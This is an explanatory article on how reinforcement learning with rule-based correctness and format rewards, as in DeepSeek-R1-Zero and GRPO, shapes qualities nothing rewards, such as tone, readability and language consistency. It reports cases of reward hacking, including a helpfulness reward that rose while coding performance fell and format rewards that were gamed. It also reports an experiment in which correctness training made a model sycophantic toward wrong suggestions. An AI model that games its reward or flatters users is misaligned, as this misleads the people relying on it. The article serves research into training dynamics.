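# What reinforcement learning leaves out when it rewards only correct answers and correct format

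## How rule-based rewards train a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words of them, before giving an answer. Developers produce this behaviour mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. For mathematics and programming, the scoring procedure is usually a fixed program that checks whether the final answer is right and, often, whether the output has the required format. Such a program does not measure tone, readability, faithfulness to an assigned character or attention to the person who asked.

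The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature* that September, reports that the model became very good at competition mathematics, but that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

### The stages of training

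Every such model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the Nature paper. A pretrained model completes text but does not yet answer questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, known online as the RLHF Book, includes an example in which a pretrained model from Meta continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by Jeb Bush, John McCain and scraps of dated web pages.

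Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) conventionally comes next. Developers collect example prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The model learns the question-and-answer form and the manner of the examples.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's RLHF Book describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. In one of its examples, a person is panicking about a presentation the next day. A preference comparison can distinguish a blunt reply that tells them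 to stop overthinking it from a warmer one that acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the four. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, coined the name for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that verifies the answer. The institute applied it after preference training, to mathematics and to instructions for which a program can check compliance. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant paradigm for the post-training (all training after pretraining) of large reasoning models. But developers seldom use it alone. Lambert points out that models trained with a great deal of RLVR still go through large amounts of RLHF, and DeepSeek added further stages to turn the R1-Zero approach into DeepSeek-R1, the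 model it offered to the public.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The "policy" is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the expected reward, so that training can respond to the difference between the actual reward and the estimate. GRPO needs no second network because it estimates the expected reward from the policy's other responses to the same question.

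So a step starts with sampling. For each question the policy writes a group of responses; for R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 per step. The scoring program gives response number i a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is right, its advantage rises to +3.87, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, no reward differs from the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate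 the model, describes some later recipes that discard such groups.

The advantage is a single number that applies to every token in the response, whether the token is part of the decisive line of algebra or filler.

The update then changes the policy's weights so that responses with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so. For each response the quantity to maximise is

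min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

Here ρ is the probability that the updated policy gives the response, divided by the probability that the policy gave it at sampling time. Clipping removes any further gain from pushing ρ past a set range, which keeps one batch of samples from moving the policy too far. The last term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This estimate is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. If the policy gives a token half the probability that the reference model does, q is 2 and the estimate is about 0.31.

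The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that can constrain style without a rule about style. It penalizes every departure from the reference model, in wording as well as in mathematics. In R1-Zero, it probably did little to protect style, for three reasons. Its coefficient β was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the penalty kept the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the starting model. Finally, the starting model was a raw pretrained model, which had no assistant style to preserve.

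Other developers drop the penalty. Zhang and colleagues list four recipes that perform well without it. They also describe a Skywork-OR1 experiment in which the penalty kept the policy so close to the reference model that its mathematics score stopped improving. Two other projects in the survey kept the penalty and also made large gains, so the evidence does not show that removing it is necessary. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which uses the same advantage formula with a rule-based verifier, still omits the KL term.

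GRPO does not depend on where the rewards come from. DeepSeek first used it with a learned reward model, in *DeepSeekMath*, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Anything R1-Zero's training fails to measure is therefore due to its reward rather than to GRPO.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned points for

Guo and colleagues define that reward as a sum of two parts with equal weight:

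Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

For mathematics, the prompt requires the final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. For competition programming, a compiler runs the code against prepared test cases. A program can also check the answers to logic problems. The need for a check also affected which tasks were chosen. The mathematics data contained no proofs because, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains, their correctness is difficult to determine.

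The format reward goes to responses that put the reasoning between a pair of tags. A short template tells the model to think first and answer afterwards, and the tags separate the two so that people can inspect the reasoning. DeepSeek set no requirement on how the reasoning should proceed because it wanted to see what the model would develop unprompted. It also skipped supervised fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration. After pretraining, R1-Zero therefore received no examples of what a good answer sounds like, only scores for correctness and format.

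In practice, the format reward may soon have stopped affecting training. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the replications that Zhang and colleagues survey, it reached its maximum within about 60 steps. Once every response in a group earns the format point, that point adds the same constant to every reward and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, so the advantage depends only on correctness. Zhang and colleagues also report that no rigorous experiment has established whether the format reward helps.

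Many developers copied the approach because of its results. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer across several samples. (The first version of the paper, from January 2025, reported 71.0% rather than 77.9%.) On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. These scores have since been surpassed. By May 2025, Zhang and colleagues listed OpenAI's o4-mini at 93.4% on the same AIME. But R1-Zero's results showed that a pretrained model could learn to reason from a verifier and hard questions, with no human demonstrations of reasoning.

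### Why DeepSeek refused a learned reward model

A reward model could have scored clarity or tone alongside correctness, but Guo and colleagues give three reasons for not using one on reasoning tasks. The main reason is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. A reward model approximates human judgement from a limited set of comparisons, and over thousands of steps the policy finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. The other two reasons are that retraining the reward model to keep it accurate as the policy changes takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek knew this from continually retraining the reward model in the iterative version of GRPO that it tried in *DeepSeekMath*.

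DeepSeek also has direct evidence of reward hacking. When it used a learned reward for helpfulness in training DeepSeek-R1 (not R1-Zero), the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, as a training curve in *DeepSeek-R1* shows. This is only one curve from one developer, and it shows damage to reasoning without separately measuring whether the responses became more or less helpful to people.

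Later writers make a similar case for rule-based rewards. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that a program scores consistently and takes very little compute, and that developers who know exactly what the reward computes can reason about what it encourages the model to do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, finds that rule-based rewards need little compute, are interpretable and are less open to reward hacking. It also discusses the drawback of sparse feedback, since the model gets a single yes or no for a response that may be thousands of tokens long.

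Fixed rules can also misgrade answers, as when an answer matcher rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form. During the construction of Bespoke-Stratos, a training dataset, replacing fixed rules with a language model to judge mathematical answers raised the share of examples kept from 25% to 73%, according to a survey by Zhang and colleagues. A lenient judge might account for some of that increase, but hardly all of it. The survey also cites replications in which format rewards led to reward hacking.

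The more serious limit is the range of tasks that rules can score. Guo and colleagues concede that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. *What Broke &amp; Why* advises making a task verifiable wherever possible, but admits that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be. The case for rules is good wherever an answer key exists, but it gives no reason to think that qualities without an answer key will turn out well without being rewarded.

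### Unrewarded and penalised qualities

Subjective qualities here are those that have no answer key and need judgement, such as a response's tone, fidelity to a persona, or fit to the user. For example, a patient just home from hospital might write that she is terrified of getting her medicine wrong. The label reads 5 ml, three times a day, and she asks how much that is per day. One response puts "15 ml" between the answer tags and stops. Another gives the same total, reminds her to split it into three doses, tells her that plenty of people worry about this on the first day, and suggests ticking off each dose on paper and ringing the pharmacist if she loses count.

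Most people would want the second reply. Under R1-Zero's rules, with a program that extracts the amount from the answer, both replies earn one point for accuracy and one for format. If they are in the same group, they have the same advantage regardless of the other responses, so the update reinforces both equally. How considerate a reply is doesn't affect its score.

If the checker instead compares everything between the answer tags with the string "15 ml", the considerate reply fails the match and scores zero for accuracy. It may then get a negative advantage while the curt reply gets a positive one, in which case training penalises consideration even though nobody intended it to.

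Some rule-based rewards ignore response length, while others penalise it. R1-Zero's reward had no term for length, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. DAPO, a later recipe in Zhang and colleagues' survey, deliberately penalises length by subtracting reward once a response passes a set limit. The training algorithm can also affect length without an explicit term in the reward. PPO applies its KL penalty to each token, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this may implicitly penalise long responses. The original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length, which, according to work that Zhang and colleagues summarise, favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

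When a rule penalises a quality, training pushes the model away from it, and a developer can often relieve that pressure by correcting the rule. It is harder to predict what happens to a quality that goes unrewarded, because the reward pushes it in no particular direction. Correcting the checker will not help, since it already works as intended. The training problems were in mathematics, code and logic, so any effect on how a model talks to a frightened patient has to carry over from quite different material.

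## How a quality changes when nothing rewards it

A reward that ignores tone can still change it, because reinforcement learning acts on whole responses. When GRPO makes a correct response more probable, it also makes that response's wording and tone more probable. If a tone appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, training on mathematics alone can make it more common. The size of the effect depends largely on how strongly tone correlates with correctness, and the KL penalty limits it less than one might expect.

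### Tone in a group of four responses

Suppose the policy answers the patient's question about her medicine four times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if its total is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two answers are right, and both are curt. One of the two wrong answers is warm.

| Response | Tone | Total | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | curt | right | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | curt | right | 1 | +1 |
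| 3 | warm | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | curt | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes two of the curt replies more likely and one less likely, while it makes the only warm reply less likely. Warmth becomes rarer, even though it isn't part of the reward and the warm reply failed only on its arithmetic. The advantage applies to every token in a reply, so the sentence of reassurance becomes less likely along with the miscalculation.

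With only four responses in a group, the pairing of tone and answer is largely chance, and over thousands of groups these chance pairings mostly cancel out. A real correlation between tone and correctness doesn't cancel out, and because the reward ignores tone, it can shift the model's tone in either direction. A small model might make more arithmetic mistakes when it is also writing reassurance, in which case training would make it less warm. Or it might read the label more carefully when it attends to the patient's worry, in which case the same training would make it warmer.

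If all four replies were curt, training on that group would not make the model more or less curt. A format point that every response earns also cancels out, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero. In *Mental-R1*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a model for mental health assessment with a format reward for five stages of reasoning in a fixed order and a weighted reward for the right answer. They point out that once format compliance stabilises, the weight on the answer reward stops mattering too, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

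While only some responses follow the required format, a format reward can change the pressure on tone. Suppose the required tags earn a point and only responses 1 and 3 use them. The rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The warm reply now gets no push, because its format point makes up for its wrong answer. Without the tags, it would have had the lowest score in the group.

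### The style competence filter

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derived where this kind of pressure would lead if training reached its optimum. They wanted to explain why models trained with verifiable rewards seemed to play assigned characters less faithfully. Their objective is the standard one:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model can be computed from the reference model's probabilities. The probability of each response is multiplied by e^(1/β) if its answer is right, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Every right response therefore gains by the same factor, whatever its style.

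Now group the responses by style. Let μ(s) be the chance that the reference model answers correctly when it writes in style s. A fraction μ(s) of that style's probability gets the factor e^(1/β), and the remaining 1 − μ(s) keeps a factor of 1. Adding the two gives

new share of s ∝ old share of s × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) μ(s)]

Oh and colleagues call the bracket the style's competence. This competence grows with μ, so training favours styles in which the model tends to be right, even though the verifier checks only the answer.

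Suppose a warm style with accuracy μ = 0.5 and a terse style with μ = 0.7 each start at a 50% share, and β is 0.5. Then e^(1/β) is about 7.39. The bracket is 4.19 for warm and 5.47 for terse, so warm's new share is 4.19 / (4.19 + 5.47), or about 43%. Weakening the penalty further makes little difference. As β approaches 0, the shares become proportional to the accuracies, and warm falls to 0.5 / 1.2, or about 42%.

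The effect is mild for a 20-point gap in accuracy because the optimal policy also becomes more accurate within each style. With β at 0.5, accuracy rises from 50% to 88% among warm responses and from 70% to 95% among terse ones, so terse responses have lost most of their advantage by the end of training. Under this formula, a style disappears only if the model is almost never right when using it.

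The formula also relies on a simplifying assumption. Oh and colleagues assume that the model first settles on a style and then reasons in a way that depends on the style and the problem. Their measurements give some evidence that style and accuracy are linked. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, their base model scored between 28.6% and 46.0% depending on the persona it was told to adopt. But a persona can change the mathematics a model attempts as well as its tone, so this range probably overstates the effect of tone alone.

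The assumption looks weakest for the final replies of reasoning models. These models work out the answer between the reasoning tags before they write the reply. If the tone of the reply doesn't affect the completed reasoning, μ is the same for a warm reply and a terse one, and the filter doesn't change the tone. The filter is much more likely to change the style of the reasoning itself, since that style can affect whether the answer is correct.

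### One problem and twenty

Oh and colleagues proved the formula only for a single problem, so the following extension to several is an illustration. Suppose the patient asks 20 questions in one conversation and the model must keep one tone throughout. The reward is the number of right answers, and the KL penalty on the choice of tone applies once. If the accuracies for each question are the same as before, each question multiplies warm's weight relative to terse by 4.19/5.47, or about 0.77. Over 20 questions, that multiplies it by about 0.005, so warm's share falls from 50% to about 0.5%.

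This result depends heavily on how often the penalty applies. In ordinary training, each problem is a separate prompt with its own KL penalty. If 20 such prompts share one tone, the penalty on changing tone counts 20 times, as do the rewards. The best shared tone then depends on the geometric mean of the 20 factors instead of their product. For 20 identical problems, that mean equals the factor for a single problem, so warm stays at 43%.

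The gap also has to favor the same style consistently. If terse responses do better on ten problems and warm ones do better on the other ten by the same margin, the factors cancel and the shares stay at 50%. A training set of only competition mathematics is less likely to balance this way than a varied one.

Finally, this requires the model to use one style for everything. A language model can be terse with an equation and gentle with a patient, and if it keeps the two styles apart, selection on equations need not affect its style with patients. *Physics of RL*, a toy model posted on the forum LessWrong, formalises the related intuition that training on diverse tasks might favour patterns of thinking that apply across many of them, provided that an update on one task transfers to the others. Whether style transfers from mathematics to conversation is an empirical question.

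### Following a trait through training

The style competence filter describes an end point. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a rule for each step along the way. They define a trait as any property that one can score in a prompt and response, such as warmth. For each response, let s be its trait score and let ω be its probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then

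change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

The new average is E[ωs], the old average with each response weighted by ω. Subtracting the old average, E[s], gives the change. Because the probabilities still add up to 1, the average of ω is 1, so the change equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s.

In the group of four, suppose each response starts with a probability of 25%, and the update moves the right ones to 30% and the wrong ones to 20%. Then ω is 1.2 for the right responses and 0.8 for the wrong ones. The share of warm responses falls from 25% to 20%, a change of −0.05, which equals the covariance.

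Biologists call this the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiking" for traits that rise or fall without being a target of the reward. They compare these traits to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared in silver foxes when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred the animals only for tameness.

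For a trait that one can read from the text, the equation is true by algebra, so no experiment could refute it. Soubki and colleagues' predictions match the observed changes, which shows that a modest sample of responses is enough to estimate the covariance well. They describe the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them. We learn more about tone from how the traits changed in their experiments.

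In their simplest experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden quality determined each response's chance of a reward. A separate trait correlated with that quality but played no part in the reward. The trait became more common where the correlation was positive and less common where it was negative. Because the researchers built the correlation in, the result confirms the logic but doesn't show how often such correlations occur in language models.

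Soubki and colleagues then trained a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included someone's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. In separate runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control run had no suggestions. They measured sycophancy by giving the model 512 new questions with wrong suggestions and checking whether its answer changed when the suggestion did. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. In the 10%, 25% and control runs, sycophancy ended near zero.

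The dividing line makes sense because the example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and following it earns no extra reward. But this also makes sycophancy an imperfect stand-in for tone. Copying a suggestion that is usually right directly increases the model's reward, while adding a warm sentence after the answer doesn't affect it. The experiment shows that a correctness reward can produce a bad habit, but not that a habit with no effect on correctness will change as much.

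The third experiment comes closer to that case. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and tracked 15 internal features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate, often interpretable, components. At the start, five of the features correlated positively with reward, five negatively and five hardly at all. Over 20 updates, the first five generally became more active and the next five less active, while the last five, which served as controls, stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although accuracy kept improving after that.

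Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, so a given response always had the same score, and any change had to come from the model writing different responses. Otherwise, the Price equation would need a second term for changes in the score itself. They did not label the features, so we can't tell whether any of them related to tone. But the experiment shows that properties outside the reward can change within a few updates, and that their initial correlation with the reward roughly predicts the direction.

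A covariance gives the total change in a trait but does not separate its causes. A developer who sees warmth declining would want to know whether warm replies are more often wrong or merely more likely to fail a format check, because only the second problem calls for a new checker. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, addresses this question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published on December 3, 2026. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team verified the framework across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Their main concern is misaligned traits, and they hope developers who can identify the pressure behind such a trait will be able to remove the cause. They also want measurements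 that let researchers compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate discussion of how traits change.

The starting point matters too, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. In the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no response displays can neither rise nor fall, however strongly it would have correlated with quality. A style that has become rare has few chances to recover, because few groups contain it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate how these "rich-get-richer" dynamics depend on the model's state before reinforcement learning begins. Two developers who use the same reward could therefore end up with models that have different manners.

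### Why the KL penalty protects style only weakly

A policy that stayed close enough to its reference model would keep its tone, but the KL penalty for abandoning a tone is very small. If warm and terse responses start at 50% each and the policy drops warmth entirely, the change adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence. The resulting penalty is 0.0007 points of reward with R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, and 0.028 with the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*.

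Suppose that training cannot make the model more accurate within either style, so the policy can increase its reward only by changing the mixture. Moving from an even mixture to terse responses alone raises average accuracy from 60% to 70%, which increases the average reward by 0.1. This increase is larger than the penalty at either coefficient.

In this case, the optimal share of each style is proportional to its old share times e^(μ/β), which reduces the warm style's share much more than the style competence filter does. That share would be 40% with β at 0.5, about 0.7% at 0.04, and effectively zero at 0.001. The 42% floor in the earlier calculation therefore depends on the model learning to be right in both styles. A real model probably falls somewhere in between, since it can improve in both styles, but this takes time and changing tone may raise its score sooner.

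GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. When one response in 16 is right, the advantages of right and wrong responses differ by about 4.1 instead of 1, so the penalty is about a quarter as strong relative to the reward.

A KL penalty with β high enough to preserve tone would also have discouraged the long reasoning that R1-Zero learned, because that reasoning was a very large departure from the pretrained model. In the sparse autoencoder experiment, the features moved despite a small KL penalty towards the initial policy.

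DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model after each of the run's 26 stretches of 400 steps, which removed another part of the protection. After each replacement, the penalty no longer applied to changes the model had already made. If the model had become terser during the first 400 steps, the penalty during the next 400 would have discouraged a return to its earlier style.

The style competence filter illustrates what this could do. Suppose that each stretch brings new problems with the same gap in accuracy, that one style serves them all, and that training reaches the optimum for β = 0.5 before each replacement of the reference model. Warm's share is 43% after the first stretch, 37% after the second, 21% after the fifth and 6.5% after the tenth. After 20 stretches it is about 0.5%, as in the long conversation with the patient, although here each problem has a separate penalty. With a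 fixed reference model, the share would have stayed at 43%.

If the same problems came back in every stretch, however, the resets would have much less effect. Replacing the reference and training to the optimum again would be equivalent to using a smaller β from the start, and the share could not fall below 42%. Actual training lies between these cases, because training on some problems narrows the gap on others. DeepSeek's coefficient was also far below 0.5, and 400 steps may not have been enough to reach an optimum. The calculation shows how resets let small shifts accumulate, but it doesn't estimate how far R1-Zero's style moved. Resets would put more at risk in a model that started with an assistant's manner, which R1-Zero did not.

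### Rewarding only the format

Even correctness can go unrewarded. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, a post on LessWrong, describes training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked the model to solve each problem step by step and put its final answer between tags. In the first run, the reward depended only on the tags.

The share of responses in the required format rose from 43.8% to 100% over 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, when it fell to 6.0% as the share in the required format reached 96.8%. A response counted as accurate if its last number was the right answer, with or without tags.

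The post also reports the opposite experiment, which rewarded only accuracy and accepted the right number anywhere in the response. Last-number accuracy rose from 25.8% to 33.5%, while compliance with the format fell from 39.0% to 6.2%, even though the prompt still included the instruction to use the tags.

If the starting model was right less often when it used the tags, that would explain both declines. Perhaps it used the tags mostly when it answered without working through the steps. Rewarding either property would then select against the other, just as the group of four selected against warmth. This explanation is a guess, and each result comes from one run of a very small model evaluated on 50 problems. Still, accuracy in the format-only run was at or below 6% at all five later checks, so a measurement fluke is unlikely.

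A format-only reward does not always have this effect. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that rewarding responses only for containing an answer box raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 19.8 percentage points. Other popular open models, including Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B, did not show the same pattern of gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who quote the format gain as 16.4 points, question the baselines behind results of this kind. They argue that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original given a few worked examples in its prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to present answers in the format the test requires.

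In the same experiment, random rewards raised the score by 15.8 points. Random rewards do not correlate with any property of a response, so selection by the reward cannot explain the gain. Either some other part of training changed the model, or the original score understated what the model could do. The Price equation still holds, because ω records the actual change in probability, whatever caused it. But a developer who predicts changes in tone from the correlation between tone and reward alone could miss an effect of this size.

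In its third run, *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument* combined the two rewards, weighting accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Format compliance rose from 39.0% to 83.8%. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%, nearly as much as when it was the only reward, although the author had expected the easier reward to crowd out the harder one.

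## What DeepSeek-R1's training stages show

DeepSeek published test scores for R1-Zero, three intermediate versions of R1, and the finished model. Comparing these scores helps show, at full scale, what rule-based rewards left out and which later stages supplied it.

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and that the model did poorly at writing and open-domain questions (questions on any subject, often with no single right answer). *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that on mathematics problems, the part of the response meant for the user contained only the final answer. DeepSeek links the language mixing to pretraining data that was mostly Chinese and English. R1-Zero had not learned to respond like an assistant before this training, and DeepSeek gives no preference scores for the pretrained model, so these faults show what the training failed to teach rather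 than what it made worse.

Two tests in the table below, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, measure general preference. The model answers open-ended requests, and an LLM judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, compares its replies with a reference model's. A higher score means the judge preferred the model's replies more often, and AlpacaEval adjusts for reply length. The AIME column gives the percentage of competition problems solved.

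| Version | How DeepSeek trained it | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Pretrained model, then RL with rule-based rewards | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | Pretrained model, then SFT on thousands of rewritten reasoning examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then RL with rule-based rewards and a language reward | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | Pretrained model, then SFT on about 800,000 examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
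| R1 | Dev3, then RL with rule-based rewards, a language reward and reward models | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

Dev1 and Dev3 started again from the pretrained model. Only Dev2 and R1 were trained from the version in the row above, so only their rows show how a stage changed an existing model.

### Rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning

To make the training data for Dev1, DeepSeek ran R1-Zero on thousands of reasoning prompts and kept responses with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of the data, using their versions as examples. People checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's conventional assistant built on the same pretrained model, translated reasoning into the language of the question and replaced R1-Zero's bare answer with a full solution.

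The rewriting also changed the pronouns in the reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, but DeepSeek chose "I" because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this choice as mainly product-driven and warns that such reasoning may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Dev1 scored about twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval and 23 points higher on Arena-Hard. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its output, Dev1 scored 71.7 and R1-Zero 46.6. Dev1 had been through no reinforcement learning, so a few thousand examples supplied much of what R1-Zero lacked. But the judge for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard saw only the final replies, so those scores don't measure whether the reasoning became easier to read. If R1-Zero often gave bare answers to open-ended requests too, much of the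 gain in those scores may have come from Dev1 giving full replies.

Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to Dev1's small training dataset rather than to its readable reasoning, and the training history supports them. Dev1 started from a pretrained model that scored 15.6% on AIME and reached 59.0% by imitating examples alone, without any of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

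### Reasoning practice from Dev1 to Dev2

Dev1 already wrote in a presentable style when DeepSeek trained it on roughly 80,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. This stage comes closest to testing how correctness rewards affect a model's existing style. As with R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty and regularly replaced the reference model, so little prevented Dev1's style from changing.

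AIME accuracy rose by 15 points and the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,534 to 1,687. On the two preference tests, the Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8 points and the AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7. The IF-Eval score barely changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning-oriented training had limited influence on what users prefer, which seems right. The fall on Arena-Hard is small, they give no margin of error for it, and AlpacaEval moved the opposite way, so the results of this stage don't prove that reasoning training ruins a model's manner.

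The tone of Dev2's replies could still have shifted without changing the scores much, because a judge's verdict reflects accuracy and a reply's other qualities together. If the replies became more accurate but less considerate, the two changes could largely cancel out. Even so, the large gain in mathematics at this stage brought no comparable gain in general preference.

### The language consistency reward

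DeepSeek made one addition to the rule-based reward at this stage, to stop the model from mixing languages:

Language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

A response to an English question scores 0.9 for language consistency if 10% of its reasoning is in Chinese, and DeepSeek adds this score directly to the rest of the reward. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so the effect of losing 0.1 depends on how the other responses score, even though a right answer earns a full point.

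Suppose four responses all use the required format. Two are right and two are wrong, and in each pair one response is wholly in English and one is 10% Chinese. The accuracy and language rewards add up to 2.0 and 1.9 for the right responses and 1.0 and 0.9 for the wrong ones, which gives advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Correctness affects these advantages much more than language does. Now suppose that all four are right, with two wholly in English and two 10% Chinese. The advantages are +1 for the English responses and −1 for the mixed ones. Right and wrong answers would get the same advantages if half the group were right and there were no language reward. The language reward therefore has the most influence on problems the model already solves every time, because the responses don't differ in correctness.

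DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. As training continued, language consistency stayed stable with the reward and gradually deteriorated without it. Mathematics performance was comparable, but coding performance was slightly worse with the reward, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

This comparison is better evidence of drift than anything in the stage table, because the two runs differ only in the reward. The 7B model had learned from the same cleaned-up examples as Dev1, yet correctness training still reduced a quality that nothing rewarded. The slight loss in coding might mean that mixing languages helps a little with some problems, in which case rewarding correct answers would encourage it. But one comparison on a small model is weak evidence for that explanation. The result also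 concerns only the language of the reasoning, so it doesn't show that the tone of a finished reply would drift in the same way.

The formula is also a narrow measure of readability. Reasoning written entirely in English earns full marks even if it is tangled, while reasoning about how to translate a Chinese proverb loses marks for quoting it. Even after training with this reward, R1 might still reason and reply in English when the user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

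### Adding general examples

For Dev3, DeepSeek sampled responses from Dev2 and kept the correct ones, discarding reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some of the new questions, a fixed rule could not easily match responses to the reference answers, so DeepSeek-V3 judged whether they agreed. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more examples, some reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data, covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks.

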